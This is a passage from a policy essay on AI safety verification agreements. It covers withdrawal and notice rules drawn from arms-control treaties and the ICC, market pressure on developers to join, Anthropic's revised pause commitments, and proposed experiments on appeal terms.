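Accused states have sometimes withdrawn from inspections instead of answering for a violation. Wasil and colleagues recount that in January 2023 the United States formally reported Russia's noncompliance with New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and that Russia suspended its participation the next month. The report may not have caused the suspension, since Russia had already stopped inspections the previous August and blamed the suspension on Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could inspect the other to confirm it.

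Notice periods for withdrawal are meant to leave time for a response. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, which North Korea gave in March 1993, soon after inspectors had demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it decided to leave in January 2003, it claimed it had to wait only one more day. An AI agreement should state that a developer that withdraws its notice must start the full period again if it later decides to leave.

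A longer notice period does little good if the case ends when the member leaves. The International Criminal Court has a better rule, under which a state remains answerable for crimes committed while it was a member. The Philippines gave notice that it would leave in March 2018, weeks after the court's prosecutor began examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs, and its membership ended a year later. The court continued the case, and Philippine police arrested Duterte on its warrant in March 2025.

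Larkfield's agreement could similarly let an appeal continue after Larkfield left, and let the tribunal keep Larkfield's deposit if Larkfield lost. The intermediary would carry out a final inspection during the notice period and would have to protect Larkfield's secrets afterwards.

Strict exit rules can discourage honest developers from joining as well. A developer may worry that a rival will gain control of the intermediary, and the right to leave protects it if that happens. The members could let any developer without an open finding leave at short notice, and require an accused developer to stay only until a fixed deadline for its appeal. Companies that release new flagship models within months of each other would be reluctant to accept a notice period of several years.

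### Pressure from customers, insurers and the law

Other parties can make it expensive for a developer to stay out. The chemical treaty restricts trade in some listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, and American chemical companies estimated they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed outside. They campaigned for the treaty, whereas the drug companies faced no comparable loss from staying outside the biological weapons protocol.

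American nuclear utilities had a similar reason to belong to INPO, the industry's inspection institute, because their own mutual insurer made membership a condition of coverage. A cloud provider or a large customer could likewise ask AI developers for a current attestation. Developers would take a legal risk by organising such pressure themselves, because an agreement among competitors not to deal with outsiders could break competition law. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules limit the penalties a trade association can impose on its own members.

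If this pressure brought in every developer, careful or not, membership would no longer be evidence of a developer's intentions. That would be acceptable if the inspections were good, since customers could then rely on the attestations. The pressure would also make a wrong accusation more damaging, because a developer that lost its attestation might lose its insurance and customers at the same time. An adverse finding in the week of a share sale could do more damage than the agreed penalty, and Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings. Customers and insurers should therefore wait for the appeal before they cut off an accused developer, unless its model poses an immediate danger.

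### Anthropic's pause commitment

A developer also has to consider whether its rivals will keep their promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

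Besides citing competition, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Its account deserves some suspicion, because a company has an interest in finding good reasons to drop an expensive promise. Still, the new policy does not entirely abandon the idea of a pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes its commitment to delay models depend on competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match their level of protection and delay its own models until it can. If it is clearly ahead of all competitors, it will delay as needed until it can make such an argument itself or no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic acknowledges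 that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

An intermediary could provide some of that information. Clean attestations for every competitor would help activate the first promise, but a single wrong accusation could suspend it, because the promise depends on all of them. An appeal would then protect the other developers' restraint as well as the accused developer's business. A missed violation would instead hold Anthropic to a promise that one of its competitors was breaking.

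The episode is good evidence that a developer's unilateral promises are fragile when rivals do not match them, but weaker evidence about appeals, because no outside finding against Anthropic prompted the change.

### What developers' choices could reveal

No developer is known to have been offered such an agreement, so none has publicly refused to join one because of its appeal rules. Researchers at METR and Redwood worried that they might deter developers from inviting evaluators in, which was a reasonable guess.

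Negotiations would provide the first data. Before anyone was accused, a neutral adviser could privately ask each developer which terms it would need to sign, and publish the totals without names. If developers with clean records mostly asked for independent rechecking and protection of secrets, that would support the first prediction. The second would gain support if the strongest demands for vetoes and quick exits came from developers with poor records.

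The compliance records of later joiners would be more convincing than stated demands. Suppose the members added an appeal and more developers joined. The first prediction implies that the newcomers would comply about as well as existing members, while the second implies that they would commit more violations. The members would have to measure compliance through random inspections with a known error rate. Counting the findings that survived appeal would mislead them, because the appeal itself would reduce the count.

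There are too few frontier developers for a statistical test, but an organiser could run one with a larger group of smaller AI companies. The organiser might offer 40 companies the same agreement but include an appeal for only 20 of them, chosen at random. If 12 of those 20 joined and only 6 of the others did, the result would be inconclusive, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if the appeal made no difference. If 14 joined instead of 12, the chance would be about one in 40. The largest developers might respond differently, because a small company has fewer secrets and less revenue at stake than OpenAI or Google.
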